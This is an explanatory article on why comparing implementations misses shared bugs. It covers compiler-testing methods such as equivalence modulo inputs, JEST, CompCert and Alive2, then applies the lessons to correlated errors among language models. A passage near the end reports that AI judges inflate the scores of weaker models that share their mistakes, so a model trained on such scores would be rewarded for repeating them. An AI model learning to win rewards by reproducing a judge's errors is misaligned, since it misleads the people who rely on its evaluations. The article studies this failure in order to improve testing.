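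### Why comparison raises the shared proportion

Knight warned that comparison leaves a growing share of identical failures. For example, suppose a group of compilers has 100 different bugs, five of which are present in every compiler and always give the same wrong output. Comparison can find the other 95 but not these five. If developers then fix 90% of the 95, an average of 9.5 remain, along with all five shared bugs. The shared proportion rises from 5% to 5/14.5, or 34%.

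| Other bugs fixed | Bugs remaining | Silent shared bugs | Shared proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 50% | 52.5 | 5 | 10% |
| 90% | 14.5 | 5 | 34% |
| 99% | 5.95 | 5 | 84% |

The compilers improve at every step, since the total number of bugs falls while the number of shared bugs stays the same. But checking one compiler against another gives less protection than the lower failure rate suggests, and in the worst case the two end up failing on exactly the same inputs.

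Tests with known correct answers can also remove shared bugs. If a common suite of such tests finds 80 of the 100 bugs, including four of the five shared ones, 20 bugs remain and one is shared. If comparison then removes 90% of the other 19, an average of 2.9 bugs remain. The shared proportion is again 34%, but only one silent shared bug remains instead of five. A developer therefore can't tell from the proportion alone whether common testing has done harm.

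Cai and colleagues' acceptance tests probably worked this way. Shared tests do the most damage when their expected answers are wrong, or when developers treat passing them as proof that the program is correct.

Sharing code involves a similar trade-off. Suppose two separately written libraries have 20 bugs each, with two in common. If the two teams worked on one library instead, they might reduce the number to eight. Each user would then face eight bugs instead of 20, but a tester who compared products built on the library would miss all eight instead of two.

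## Which methods can find a bug that every implementation has?

Comparing implementations with one another can't reveal a bug that all of them have, so the tester needs something else to compare them with. This could be the same compiler's output for a slightly different program, a prediction from the text of the standard, a mathematical proof, or an answer worked out by hand. Each of these can catch shared bugs, but each adds assumptions of its own and can miss a bug where those assumptions are wrong.

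### One compiler, two equivalent programs

In *metamorphic testing*, the tester changes an input in a way that has a predictable effect on the output. Regehr's *Finding Compiler Bugs by Removing Dead Code* explains this with a program that classifies triangles. If the tester rotates a triangle, the program should give the same answer as before. If it doesn't, at least one of the two answers is wrong, though the tester may not know which.

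Simple changes to a test program, such as replacing x with x + 0, reveal few compiler bugs because the optimiser immediately undoes them. In *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, Le, Afshari and Su (2014) instead delete code that doesn't run on a chosen set of inputs. The new program is *equivalent modulo inputs* (EMI) to the original, meaning that both give the same outputs on those inputs, even if they differ on others. The paper's tool, Orion, tests a compiler in four steps.

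1. Compile a program with optimisation off, run it on the chosen inputs, and record the outputs and the lines that ran.
2. Randomly delete some of the statements that did not run.
3. Compile the shortened program with the same compiler at several optimisation levels.
4. Run the results on the same inputs and report a compiler bug if any output has changed.

Take this function:

```
int f(int n) {
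    int r = n + 1;
    if (n < 0)
        r = g(n);
    return r;
}
```

f(4) returns 5 without reaching `r = g(n)`. Deleting that statement may change the result for negative n, but f(4) must still be 5. The compiler has to translate both versions correctly for every n, even though the tester will only try 4. It may also optimise the shorter version differently, which can trigger different bugs.

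Orion found a Clang bug by modifying a program from GCC's test suite. The program passes three-byte structures to a function that checks ten values and aborts if any is wrong. All ten are right, so none of the abort calls runs. Orion deleted five of these calls, and Clang then miscompiled the program. The deletions made the function short enough for Clang to copy it into its caller. One optimisation then loaded a three-byte structure with a single four-byte read. Another treated that read as undefined, because it went past the end of the structure, and left out instructions needed to fill the structure in.

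If every compiler had the same bug, each would compile the original program correctly and the shortened one incorrectly. The compilers would agree with each other on both programs, but comparing the two programs' outputs would expose the bug.

| Mistake in every compiler | Original program | Shortened program | Comparing compilers | Comparing the two programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser bug that appears only in the shortened program | Right | Wrong | Agreement | Discrepancy |
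| Consistent misreading of the standard | Wrong | Wrong in the same way | Agreement | Agreement |

EMI misses bugs that come from misreading the standard, because the compiler makes the same error in both programs. For example, the patched Ubuntu version of GCC treated a signed 1 as larger than an unsigned 255 at every optimisation level, so Orion would have recorded the wrong result in step 1 and used it as the expected result in step 4. This gap matters in practice, since Yang and colleagues found 11 wrong-code bugs in GCC and LLVM that appeared even with optimisation off.

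In eleven months, Le and colleagues filed 195 reports for GCC and LLVM. By March 2014, developers had confirmed 147 as distinct bugs, 79 in GCC and 68 in LLVM, and had fixed 110. Of the confirmed bugs, 95 produced wrong code, 33 crashed the compiler and 19 made it extremely slow. None of the original programs had triggered a bug. These results show that EMI can find optimiser bugs without a second compiler. They don't show how many bugs the two compilers shared, because Le and colleagues count each compiler's bugs separately.

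All but four of the reports came from shortened Csmith programs. Regehr points out that these programs take no input, so code that doesn't run in one execution never runs. A perfect optimiser would remove all of it and produce the same result for both versions of a program. EMI works on these programs because real compilers are not very good at recognising such code, and because Csmith happens to generate a lot of it. In Le and colleagues' tests, an average program had 4,590 lines, of which 1,327 did not run.

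The shortened programs also lack whatever Csmith leaves out. Regehr, in *A New Compiler Fuzzing Paper*, argues that any new generator is likely to find bugs that Csmith can't, because a generator makes many small choices and nobody knows in advance which of them matter. Later EMI tools test a wider range of programs. The tool in *Finding Deep Compiler Bugs via Guided Stochastic Program Mutation* (2015) adds code as well as deleting it, and the one Sun, Le and Su describe in *Finding Compiler Bugs via Live Code Mutation* also changes code that runs. Luo, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *QEMI*, have since applied EMI to software for quantum computers, where testers have no reliable source of correct answers.

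EMI assumes that the original program has no undefined behaviour, that it always gives the same output for the same input, and that the record of which lines ran is accurate. Orion takes this record from gcov, a tool that comes with GCC. In one case, gcov marked a loop as unexecuted although a `break` inside it had run, and deleting the loop could have produced a false alarm. Orion therefore keeps any statement that contains a line marked as executed.

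### The specification as one more voter

A tester has to use the specification itself to catch a misreading that every implementation shares. *JEST* does this for JavaScript, whose standard, ECMAScript, describes much of the language as step-by-step algorithms. An earlier tool translates these steps into a program that can run JavaScript as the text describes. Debnath and colleagues, by contrast, had to write their own executable versions of RFC 5280.

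*JEST* (Park, An and colleagues, 2021) generates short JavaScript programs and alters them to reach as many steps of the standard as possible. It runs each program on the translated standard and adds assertions that check for the same final state in an engine. It then runs the programs on four engines (GraalJS, QuickJS, Moddable XS and Google's V8). If few engines fail a test, those engines are probably wrong, but if most fail, the error is probably in the standard. Park and colleagues checked each conclusion by hand.

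One test compares the number 42 with an object. JavaScript first converts the object to a primitive value, and in this test the conversion raises an error. The engines pass the error on. The 2020 edition of the standard lacked a question mark at this step, which is the notation for passing an error on, so under a literal reading the error disappears and the comparison returns false. The question mark had been missing for almost five years.

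The next table shows how many of the four engines failed the tests that revealed each bug.

| Engines that failed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine bugs | 38 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 44 |
| Specification bugs | 0 | 0 | 10 | 17 | 27 |

For 17 of the 27 specification bugs that JEST found, all four engines disagreed with the standard. If the engines had also agreed with one another, ordinary differential testing would have found nothing. Comparing engines with the standard can also expose a bug that every engine shares but the standard does not have. JEST would initially attribute the bug to the standard, so the person checking would have to notice that the engines were wrong.

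Park and colleagues found no engine bug that affected more than two engines. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because engines can influence what counts as correct. For example, the standard had said since 2015 that functions without a name have no `name` property. V8 followed the text, while the other three engines kept the property, as in earlier editions. The standards committee had already treated the text as the mistake, and V8's developers agreed to change their engine. V8 had only two bugs in the study, and both came from following the standard. A standards committee may change a rule that most implementations ignore, as with `INT_MIN % -1` in C.

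If the other three engines had also followed the faulty text, all four would have agreed with the standard, and JEST would have missed the problem. JEST also can't test parts of the standard that its programs don't reach. The programs covered 87.7% of the statements in the standard's algorithms and 78.3% of the branches.

JEST caught bugs that common test suites had missed. Park and colleagues used it to find 16 bugs in GraalJS, whose developers were already running the official JavaScript tests and two other engines' tests after every change.

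This method assumes the translation of the standard is accurate. JEST also depends on one of the engines under test, because it uses V8 to discard programs with invalid syntax. If V8 rejected a valid program, the program would never reach the other engines.

### Proving a compiler correct

CompCert's developers proved that their C compiler preserves the meaning of every program it translates, whereas tests cover only the programs that somebody runs. For the proof, which a computer checks, they wrote a mathematical description of C and of the processor's instructions. Even if every other compiler makes the same mistake in an optimisation, the proved part of CompCert can't contain it, because the proof would fail.

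In early 2011, after about six CPU-years of testing, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Yang and colleagues could not find wrong-code bugs. Its main developer had extended the proof to C's rules for converting between integer types in response to the earlier front-end bugs. By 2014, Le and colleagues had also found no bugs in the proved parts, though they tested CompCert less than GCC and LLVM.

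As with ARMOR, the proof can't catch a misreading of the standard in the formal description. Errors can also remain in unproved parts, such as the libraries that a program calls. CompCert supports only part of C and performs fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, so many users can't easily switch to it.

### Checking one optimisation at a time

Proving all of LLVM correct is impractical. It has about 2.6 million lines of C++, and recovering the underlying algorithms from so much existing code is too hard, as Lopes and Regehr explain in *Translation Validation of Bounded Exhaustive Test Cases*. *Translation validation* instead checks the result of each compilation.

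*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) checks LLVM's optimisations. It translates a function in LLVM's intermediate representation into logical formulas, both before and after an optimisation. A solver then looks for an input on which the optimised version does something that the original doesn't allow. The two versions need not be equivalent, since the optimised version may produce only one of several results that the original permits.

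One LLVM optimisation added four signed 8-bit numbers in a different order. These numbers range from −128 to 127, and in this code an overflow makes the result "poison", LLVM's term for a value that the program can't rely on. Suppose the numbers are 100, −100, 100 and −100. Adding them from left to right gives 0, then 100, then 0. LLVM added the first number to the third and the second to the fourth, which gives 200 and −200. Both are out of range, so a correct result of 0 became poison. Alive2 can find this bug even if another compiler has it too, because it doesn't rely on two compilers disagreeing.

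Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's unit tests and found 121 apparent violations, 15 of which came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests that were supposed to fail. They reported 47 new bugs, and 28 had been fixed by publication. LLVM seldom failed these tests in ordinary use because they mainly check whether the optimised code looks the way its developer expected, so a test passed even if the developer expected an incorrect optimisation. Alive2 can therefore find bugs even when the expected result in a common test suite is wrong.

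To see what Alive2 misses, Lopes and colleagues tested it on 36 randomly chosen LLVM bugs that other people had reported. It caught 29. It missed five of the other seven because it assumed that a called function never changes its caller's local variables. One involved an endless loop, which Alive2 does not support. The last needed about 65,000 iterations of a loop, and Alive2 checks only a limited number.

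Alive2 also leaves much of a large program unchecked. When LLVM compiled the database program SQLite, Alive2 examined about 12,200 pairs of functions. It proved 2,314 of them (19%) correct and found 38 violations. Most of the rest used features that it did not support or took too long to check. Lopes and colleagues also found six bugs in the solver that could lead to wrong verdicts.

### When the meaning is still in dispute

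Alive2 can identify an incorrect optimisation only after someone has defined what LLVM's instructions mean, and the English reference manual was often vague. Lopes and colleagues identified at least five possible meanings for one instruction when it receives poison, and found that different parts of LLVM relied on different ones. Each part could be correct under its own reading, but together they miscompiled real programs. The developers had to agree on a meaning before they could fix the code. In all, the project led to eight changes to the manual.

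LLVM's developers did not always agree with Lopes and colleagues, who reported some optimisations of vector instructions as wrong. After a discussion, the developers chose a meaning that made these optimisations correct. A formal description can thus help with an ambiguous specification by exposing places where developers rely on incompatible readings, though they must still decide which reading is right.

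Alive2 checks only what happens after the front end has translated the source code, so it doesn't detect misreadings of the C standard. For example, LLVM now has a label for loops that the optimiser may assume will end. If a front end wrongly put this label on the endless loop in the C program that "disproved" Fermat's Last Theorem, Alive2 would accept an optimisation that deleted the loop.

In *Finding Wrong-Code Bugs in the Wild*, Regehr suggests a tool that needs no formal description of C. It would check whether Clang's unoptimised machine code for a program is equivalent to GCC's optimised machine code. This would cover all the program's inputs at once, but it relies on more than one compiler rarely miscompiling the same program so, like ordinary differential testing, it would miss shared bugs.

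### Checking cases on which everyone agrees

A tester can also look for shared bugs by taking a random sample of the inputs on which all implementations agree and working out the correct answers by hand. The tester should do this before seeing the agreed answer, because knowing it could influence how they read the specification.

If the auditor finds no errors in a sample of 300 agreed cases, the error rate among all agreed cases is below about 1%, with 95% confidence, by the same 3/*n* bound that applied to Csmith's results. The audit works whether the bug comes from the specification, shared code or shared tests, and it requires no formal description of the language.

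Serious bugs can remain even when the error rate is below 1%. In the 2026 missile experiment, the published figures suggest that 18 programs made the same geometric mistake and failed on the same 419 inputs in a million. If a tester compared three of these programs and they always gave the same wrong answers, an audit of 300 cases where they agreed would have only a 12% chance of finding the mistake. The auditor would need to check about 7,150 cases for a 95% chance.

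The error rate is even less informative against an attacker, because the attacker chooses the input. The certificate that made OpenSSL and LibreSSL loop forever needed a non-prime modulus, which a sample of ordinary certificates would be very unlikely to contain. The libraries could give the right answer on every ordinary certificate and still hang whenever an attacker sent a malicious one.

Sampling unusual inputs separately makes shared bugs easier to find. Suppose that, among inputs on which all the implementations agree, one in 1,000 uses a rare feature, and the implementations are wrong on half of these. A random sample of 300 has only a 14% chance of including an error, while ten inputs that all use the feature would include one 99.9% of the time. But the tester has to know which features to sample. Going through the specification rule by rule is a good start, but it won't turn up cases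 the specification leaves out, such as a DNS pointer that points to itself.

The audit also depends on the auditor judging cases correctly. If the auditor notices only half of the errors, finding none in 300 cases gives an upper bound of about 2% on the true error rate, instead of 1%. If the auditor misreads a rule in the same way as the developers, the sample gives no upper bound on errors from that rule.

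Yang and colleagues found the most compiler bugs with programs of about 81 kilobytes, but nobody could reliably work out the output of such a program by hand. A script can shorten a program while preserving a disagreement between compilers, but an auditor can't use this method when the compilers agree. Audits are therefore much more practical for certificates and other short inputs than for large random programs.

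### Methods and causes

The table shows which shared bugs each method can find. A faulty rule in the specification that every implementation follows is the hardest to catch, because the implementations' outputs match both the specification and one another.

| Method | Misreading of a clear rule | Faulty rule that everyone follows | Shared code | Common test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence modulo inputs | No, if the compiler applies it consistently | No | Yes, mainly in optimisers | Yes, even when starting from the suite's own programs |
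| Specification as a voter | Yes, if a test reaches the rule | No | Yes, if a test triggers the bug | Yes, because the tests come from the specification |
| Proof, as in CompCert | Yes, if the formal description is right | No | Yes, in the proved parts | Yes, because the proof does not rely on tests |
| Translation validation, as in Alive2 | Only for rules of the intermediate representation | No | Yes, in supported optimisations | Yes, even if the suite expects the wrong result |
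| Audit of agreed cases | Yes, if the auditor reads the rule correctly | Only if the auditor questions the rule | Yes, if failures are common enough | Yes, if failures are common enough |

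## What does this teach about comparing AI models with one another?

People compare AI models for much the same reason that they compare compilers. Asking a second model is much easier than working out the right answer. But language models often agree on wrong answers, even when different companies made them, so agreement alone doesn't show that an answer is right.

### Differential testing of neural networks

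A neural network's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. A training procedure, not the developers, sets these numbers by adjusting them until the network gives suitable outputs for a collection of examples.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, applied differential testing to such networks, and *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) calls their tool the first to do so. DeepXplore starts with an input on which several networks agree, such as a photograph of a road. It calculates which small change would push one network towards a different answer while the others keep theirs, makes that change, and repeats. In one case, a self-driving network correctly turned left on a photograph but turned right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

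Pei and colleagues acknowledged that DeepXplore can't find a mistake that all the networks it compares make. They thought this unlikely because most networks are "independently constructed and trained". That was too optimistic, since in one of their own experiments, three networks for reading handwritten digits were trained on the same 60,000 images.

Another of their experiments shows why common training data matters. They trained one network on correctly labelled digits and another on a copy of the data in which 30% of the nines were labelled 1. DeepXplore generated images that the first network read as 9 and the second as 1, and the researchers used these to find 95.6% of the mislabelled images. If both networks had learned from the mislabelled copy, they would probably have made the same mistake, and comparing them would have revealed little.

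Disagreements also become harder to find as networks become more alike. When the training data of two digit-recognition networks differed by 10,000 images, DeepXplore needed 257 steps on average to find an input on which they disagreed. It needed 616 steps on average when the data differed by 100 images, and it found no such input in 1,000 steps when the data differed by one image.

### The same wrong option

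Multiple-choice tests make it easy to see whether two language models have made the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used existing answers from two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions, and Hugging Face had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated how often the two chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

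This is *s* in the difficulty model, the probability that two failing versions give the same wrong output. The last column below uses the earlier formula for *s* to estimate *c*, the share of joint failures that would have to come from equivalent mistakes if the wrong outputs in all other joint failures matched only by chance.

| Leaderboard | Same wrong option (*s*) | Expected if wrong options were equally likely | Implied *c* |
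|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 60% | 33% | 40% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% | 34% |

The two leaderboards look quite different in the first column, but much of the difference comes from the number of options.

For their third dataset, Kim and colleagues asked 20 models to rate how well each of 60 CVs suited each of 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and the human one as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. Human raters can disagree about a CV, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable judgements.

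When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they shared a developer or base architecture. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to this agreement rate, and a shared base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, but the rate was about 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

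Kim and colleagues conclude that models are converging in their errors as they improve. That may be true, but faulty questions could produce the same pattern. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 four-option questions have a wrong answer key, and that two models both answer those 20 correctly. On the other 980, the models fail independently and pick wrong options at random.

| Error rate on the sound questions | Sound questions both get wrong | Same option among these | Agreement on all joint "errors" |
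|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 157 | 52 | 41% |
| 20% | 39 | 13 | 56% |
| 10% | 10 | 3 | 78% |

Agreement nearly doubles, although the models have not become more alike, because their real errors disappear as they improve and the faulty questions remain. An especially tempting wrong option would have a similar effect. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for some wrong options being closer to correct than others.

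### Fifteen models and Colombian law

Estimating a difficulty function takes many versions, and language models are much easier to collect than separately written programs. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 four-option multiple-choice questions to 15 models from a dozen developers. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, and the least accurate scored 0.577.

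The table compares the published results with what the 15 accuracies would predict if the models failed independently.

| Result | Questions expected if failures were independent | Questions observed |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 models right | 3 | 95 |
| Majority answer right | about 300 | 257 |
| All 15 models wrong | practically 0 | 5 |

As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, the questions differ greatly in difficulty, so the models succeed together and fail together.

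The majority answer scored 0.843, below the best single model, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help. But the majority answer beat 11 of the 15 models and the average score of 0.746, so voting would help a user who had no idea which model was best. A user with good evidence for one model should rely on that model instead.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. This is weak evidence, because if 15 people each guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

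When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper doesn't explain how it counted questions that only one model failed, where agreement is automatic, and it gives no chance figure for comparison. If 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, the chance level is well above one third. With two failing models it would be 67%, because the share is one half even when their answers differ. Agreement of 87% is still high, but it isn't directly comparable with the 60% on HELM.

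Unanimous answers from all 15 models were much more reliable than majority answers. The models all agreed on the right answer to 95 questions and on a wrong answer to at most five, so at most 5% of their unanimous answers were wrong. The majority was wrong on 48 questions, but at least one model disagreed with it on at least 43 of these. Comparing answers detects shared mistakes far better than voting corrects them, as was also the case with the missile programs that coding agents wrote.

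Some of the five universal failures may be due to the questions rather than the models. One question depended on a document that the models did not receive, another was ambiguous, and a third concerned a disputed legal doctrine. In the other two, the correct option was "both" or "none", and models tended to choose a more concrete option instead.

### What predicts a shared error?

When Manrique and colleagues grouped the models in the Colombian results by how often they gave the same answer, the groups followed accuracy more than developer. Claude Opus 4.5 was grouped with Gemini 3.1 Pro and not with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The results therefore don't support the idea that a tester can avoid most shared errors by choosing models from different companies. The grouping by accuracy is partly inevitable, because two accurate models must agree on most questions.

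In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better predictor in the models' writing. They gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts and collected 50 responses per model to each prompt, then used compression to measure how much each pair of models' responses had in common. If two responses take up 100 bytes each when compressed separately and 150 when compressed together, their distance is (150 − 100)/100 = 0.5. If they had nothing in common, they would take up 200 bytes together and their distance would be 1.

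This distance also depends on which characters the models use, so Tieman and Markou repeated the measurement after shuffling the bytes in each response. They kept only the part of the distance not explained by the shuffled text. That part reflects how a model orders its characters and words.

They then compared these distances with the models' wrong answers on ten benchmarks. Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers, even after allowing for accuracy and similarity in meaning. The average rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), and the correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks. Excess agreement on errors was 0.167 in the most similar band of pairs and 0.086 in the least similar.

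The effect is consistent but small, since a correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in rank that accuracy and meaning leave unexplained. Tieman and Markou also inferred the "generative process" in the title from the text that models produce. They did not examine how the models were trained or test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a group more reliable.

Apparent similarities can also come from the test itself. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together. The questions in such a group might require the same missing knowledge. Ali gave 500 questions to 24 models four times, moving the options so that the correct answer appeared once under each letter.

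With the answer choices in their original order, the largest pattern beyond general skill followed the letter of the correct answer rather than the content of the question. The pattern depended heavily on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time. Such a model gets most questions right when the answer is A and most others wrong, which can look as if it knows some topics better than others.

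Repeated answers from a single model can mislead in the same way. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, using random numbers set by a starting value called a seed. In 12 runs where every answer had its own seed, Ali found no groups of questions that the model got right or wrong together. Such groups appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a seed, and also when they shared the worked examples in the prompt.

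Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four positions, to remove the effect of letter preferences on guesses. A weak pattern remained, but it disappeared when Ali kept only one model from each set of near-duplicates, such as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Ali did not test whether the near-duplicates failed together because of shared training data.

Ali's findings don't contradict those of Kim and colleagues. Ali recorded only whether each answer was right and set aside anything that general skill and difficulty could explain, so the analysis doesn't measure how often two models choose the same wrong option. It suggests, though, that letter preferences could account for some of that agreement.

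### The causes, part by part

Ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys correspond fairly well to faults in a specification. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level questions, and all four models missed six of them. On one, every model answered D, but the answer key listed B. Ding suspects that a minority of the questions are ambiguous or mislabelled. Such questions resemble the missing question mark in the JavaScript standard. A tester who trusts the answer key will record these cases as errors shared by the models.

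A wrong label in the training data does more damage than one in a test, because the model learns from it. The closest case in software is faulty pseudocode that several teams copy into their programs.

Developers often build a new AI model by training an existing one further, much as programmers fork a library, and the new model can inherit the old one's mistakes. On HELM, two related Llama models, one of which also handles images, chose the same option on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. For a Google model and one from the company Writer, the figure was 99.87%, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. A tester may be unable to find out what two models have in common, as with commercial compilers built on EDG's front end.

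Shared training data is a looser match to shared code. Two companies that train on the same web pages could give their models the same false belief without sharing any code. But there would be no single faulty line to correct, unlike in OpenSSL's square root function. The evidence is also indirect, because none of these language-model studies changed the training data to see whether shared errors changed too. Pei and colleagues did change it, but only for small networks that recognize digits.

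Shared benchmarks and reward signals (the scores that determine which outputs training favours) correspond to a shared test suite. If several developers tuned their models on the same benchmarks, we would expect errors that those benchmarks don't cover to survive in all the developers' models, as in Popov and Littlewood's model. The higher agreement among accurate models fits this prediction, but faulty questions could also explain it.

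Rewards could have a stronger effect when they come from another model. Kim and colleagues did not study training, but they used some models to judge others, treating the judge's answers as the answer key. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and the other model is right on 60 of those 80. Both are wrong on the other 20. If they choose the same wrong option on 12 of those, the judge gives the weaker model a score of 72 instead of 60. Kim and colleagues found that every judge inflated the scores of less accurate models in this way. A model trained on such scores would earn rewards for repeating the judge's mistakes.

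### Where the comparison with software fails

The C standard determines how a correct compiler should handle millions of programs nobody has examined, but no document does this for a language model or a self-driving network. A tester therefore can't turn the specification into one more implementation to compare with the others, as JEST does for JavaScript. A person or a reliable source has to supply the correct answer to each question.

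Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from multiple-choice tests, where someone has already supplied the answers and two models that both get a question wrong have only a few wrong options to choose from. In ordinary use, models write free text. Unlike Csmith's checksums, which can be compared exactly, two correct free-text answers would seldom match word for word, so somebody has to judge whether they mean the same thing. Performance can also change a great deal with the format. On the free-text questions about Colombian law, the study's automated judges gave no model more than 0.451 out of 1 for factual correctness.

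A compiler normally gives the same output for the same program and settings, while a language model may not. Two models can therefore disagree on one run and agree on the next. To account for this, Tieman and Markou ran each question five times on every model and compared all 25 pairs of answers.

Variation in a model's answers to the same question can even help a tester. Suppose three models each give the same wrong answer 90% of the time and the right one otherwise, with every answer independent of the others. If each model answers once, all three are wrong 73% of the time, and the tester misses the mistake. If each answers five times, all 15 answers are wrong only 21% of the time, so the tester usually sees a discrepancy.

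Comparing a model's repeated answers can expose a mistake only when the answers differ. Ding analysed sets of 50 answers from GPT-4.1 to the same question. On the graduate-level questions, at least 80% of the answers agreed in 77% of the sets, and the majority answer was wrong in nearly half of those sets. Running one model many times is like testing one compiler at several optimisation levels, because both methods miss a mistake that affects every run in the same way.

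In the most encouraging compiler results, Yang and colleagues credited compilers' different intermediate representations with protecting against shared bugs. The analogy with language models is weakest here, because nothing yet shows that the models differ internally in a way that gives the same protection. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that models are similar internally, from researchers who could translate one model's internal representation of text into another's. They suggest that this similarity may explain the shared errors, but nobody has shown that it causes them.

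### Counting models, measuring agreement and checking unanimity

A tester should start by giving each model family one vote, where a family is a group of models that come from one base model or from successive releases of one product. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes this for models that answer questions about images, and shows that it matters most when one family is much larger than the others. If all the families are the same size, counting by family doesn't help.

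The number of families is still only an upper limit on the number of independent opinions. A common formula estimates how many independent answers *N* correlated ones are worth:

*N*_eff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the example of eight answers with ρ = 0.3, which are worth only 2.6. More answers help less and less, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, or 3.3 in this case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) makes the same point about groups of models that act as judges.

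*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors in estimating unknown quantities. At that correlation, 30 answers from different models are worth about 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not noticeably more correlated than models from different families, so choosing 30 separate families might have helped very little. The tester therefore needs to measure the correlation on questions with known answers. Even then, the formula behind the 1.65 figure describes how much an average improves with more answers, not the probability that every model makes the same mistake.

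When measuring agreement on errors, the tester should compare it with chance, and the right meaning of "chance" depends on the purpose.

| Definition of chance | What it allows for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every wrong option is equally likely | The number of options | Letter preferences and tempting wrong options |
| Each model keeps its own mix of wrong letters, as in Ding's test | Letter preferences as well | Tempting wrong options |
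| Wrong answers match as often as other models' do on the same questions, as in Tieman and Markou's test | Tempting wrong options as well | Wrong answers that attract every model |

Ding's results show what the second definition adds. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them (71%), compared with the 38% expected from their letter preferences alone. For Claude Opus 4.7, the result was 6 of 12, which could be chance.

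The third definition is the best for choosing the least similar pair from a collection of models. It is poor for finding silent shared errors, because a wrong option that every model tends to choose raises the expected level of agreement, so their agreement on it looks normal.

The tester can easily avoid some of these distortions by giving every answer its own seed and asking each question several times with the options in different positions. Moving the options is a simple form of metamorphic testing, since it should not change which one is correct. When Ding put the options in random order, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer on only 56% of 48 questions.

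Finally, the tester should treat unanimous answers as unverified until someone has checked a sample of them. This takes much less work for models than for compilers, because the questions are short and shared errors appear to be more common. If 5% of unanimous answers were wrong, which was the upper limit in the Colombian study, a random sample of 59 would include at least one error 95% of the time. The sample should come from the questions the models will face in use, since an error rate measured on legal multiple-choice questions is weak evidence of the rate for medical advice or computer code. The answers used for checking should not come from another model, which may make the same mistakes.
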